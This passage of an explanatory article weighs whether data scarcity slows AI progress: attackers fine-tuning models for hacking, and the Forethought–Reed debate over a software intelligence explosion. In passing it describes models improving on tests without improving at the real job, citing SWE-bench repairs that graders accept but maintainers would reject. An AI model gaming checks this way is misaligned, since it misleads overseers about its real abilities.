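In the threshold example, better base models can close the gap faster than data collection can. Suppose that each year's new base models start 9 points higher than the last year's, and that each doubling of the data still adds 3 points. The number of examples needed to reach 70 then falls from 1,024,000 to 128,000 after one year, 16,000 after two and 2,000 after three. An attacker would benefit from this drop even without collecting any data during those three years.

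Someone who needs downloadable weights has to wait longer, because leading open models have recently been four to seven months behind closed ones on cybersecurity tasks. That lag gives defenders some time, but far less than the 85 years experts would need to write a million examples.

It is unclear how much of the recent progress came from fine-tuning data, reinforcement learning or better pretraining. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) says that the limited supply of high-quality internet text would have slowed progress in 2025 without new techniques such as reinforcement learning. It also says that much of the measured gain in training efficiency plausibly came from better data. Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, attributes most of that gain to better data and little to better algorithms.

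AI companies' spending supports the view that data matters. Transformer reports that their spending on outside data has risen to billions of dollars a year, and that by some guesses about a fifth of their computing power goes into generating data. None of these sources measures how much each cause contributed to better models. The relative contributions hardly matter to someone who fine-tunes a released model, because a better base model already combines all these improvements.

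### Whether data would slow an intelligence explosion

The forum post applied the data argument to AI progress as a whole, and Forethought has examined that claim in detail. Forethought describes a "software intelligence explosion", in which AI systems take over AI research and build better successors, which then do the research even faster, without needing more computer chips. In 2025, it compared the speed of software progress with the growth in research effort behind it, and concluded that this feedback could plausibly outpace the growing difficulty of finding new improvements.

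In its 2026 analysis, Forethought estimates that today's models learn from 100,000 to a million times as many tokens as a person ever processes. But it expects AI researchers to find methods that learn from far fewer examples. In the threshold example, a method that needed a thousandth of the data would cancel all ten doublings.

It also expects such methods to work outside the data centre where AI systems develop them. The AlphaZero learning method mastered both chess and Go, even though a network trained on chess plays Go badly. Developers could find a method using one set of digital tasks, test it on very different ones, and then try it on a few real jobs.

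Forethought does expect two shortages of data to slow progress once AI systems surpass the best people. The first is a shortage of examples to learn from. Developers can now improve training data by paying experts or copying software that people have built, but these systems will have to create better examples than any that exist. The second is a shortage of material about the new techniques they invent, which no human textbook or program will cover. Current models understand established techniques partly because they have read millions of texts about them, so later systems may at first use their own inventions less well.

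On this view, neither shortage would stop progress from accelerating, because each slows every step by about the same proportion. In Forethought's example, AI would take four months to go from human level to somewhat above it, and one more month to reach superintelligence. Shortages of data might lengthen the first step to six months and the second to one and a half, but the second would still be much faster than the first.

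That conclusion assumes that a data shortage lengthens each step by the same factor. If it made the first step 1.5 times as long and the second six times as long, both would take six months and progress would not accelerate. This could happen if more advanced work became much harder to check. Forethought also allows that progress could accelerate more than expected. If good data is already getting harder to find each year, past trends include that slowdown, and progress could speed up once the human supply has run out.

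Forethought is less confident about the period before an explosion. It says data shortages could significantly delay the automation of AI research, especially if reinforcement learning on one kind of task continues to help little with others. It also thinks a shortage of computing power could prevent an explosion altogether.

Reed made the strongest opposing case four months before Forethought's 2026 analysis. He argues that the necessary data doesn't exist for most jobs, so a more efficient learning method can't help. The internet has plenty of advice about negotiating or running a company, but few step-by-step records of people doing it. He compares training on such advice to teaching a chess program with commentary instead of games.

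He also doubts that simulations could supply the missing data. AI researchers in a data centre could not tell whether a new model was better at a job they didn't understand. They would have to rely on tests, and a model can get better at a test without getting better at the job. Reed cites a finding that human maintainers would reject nearly half of the software repairs that automatic graders accept on SWE-bench. Some information, such as what customers will buy, doesn't exist until a product reaches them. He expects AI companies to gain most other abilities only by putting models to work throughout the economy.

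Forethought estimates that collecting real-world data could still be quick. If 1,000 people in each job recorded their work for four months, AI systems would have more than 300 years of experience per job. Companies might refuse to share the records, but Forethought expects competition to overcome most refusals. Reed told Transformer that even if every employee at the chipmaker TSMC recorded and narrated their work, the first attempt to learn from the recordings would probably fail. Reed said repeated delays of this kind could add years.

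Both sides accept that AI could eventually become far more capable than people. They disagree about whether a learning method developed on digital tasks would work elsewhere with only a little real-world data, and nobody has tested this with systems as capable as the ones they describe. Forethought's case therefore undermines any claim that data needs rule out rapid progress, but it doesn't show that rapid progress is likely.

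Whether the cost of data rules out a rapid rise in dangerous abilities may depend on the field. Reed exempts programming from his argument because programs are text and the internet is full of them. Much of hacking is similar, so his argument is less reassuring about hacking than about laboratory work. But performance isn't always easy to improve even when a task's results can be checked, as OpenAI's attempt to train gpt-oss on hacking puzzles showed.
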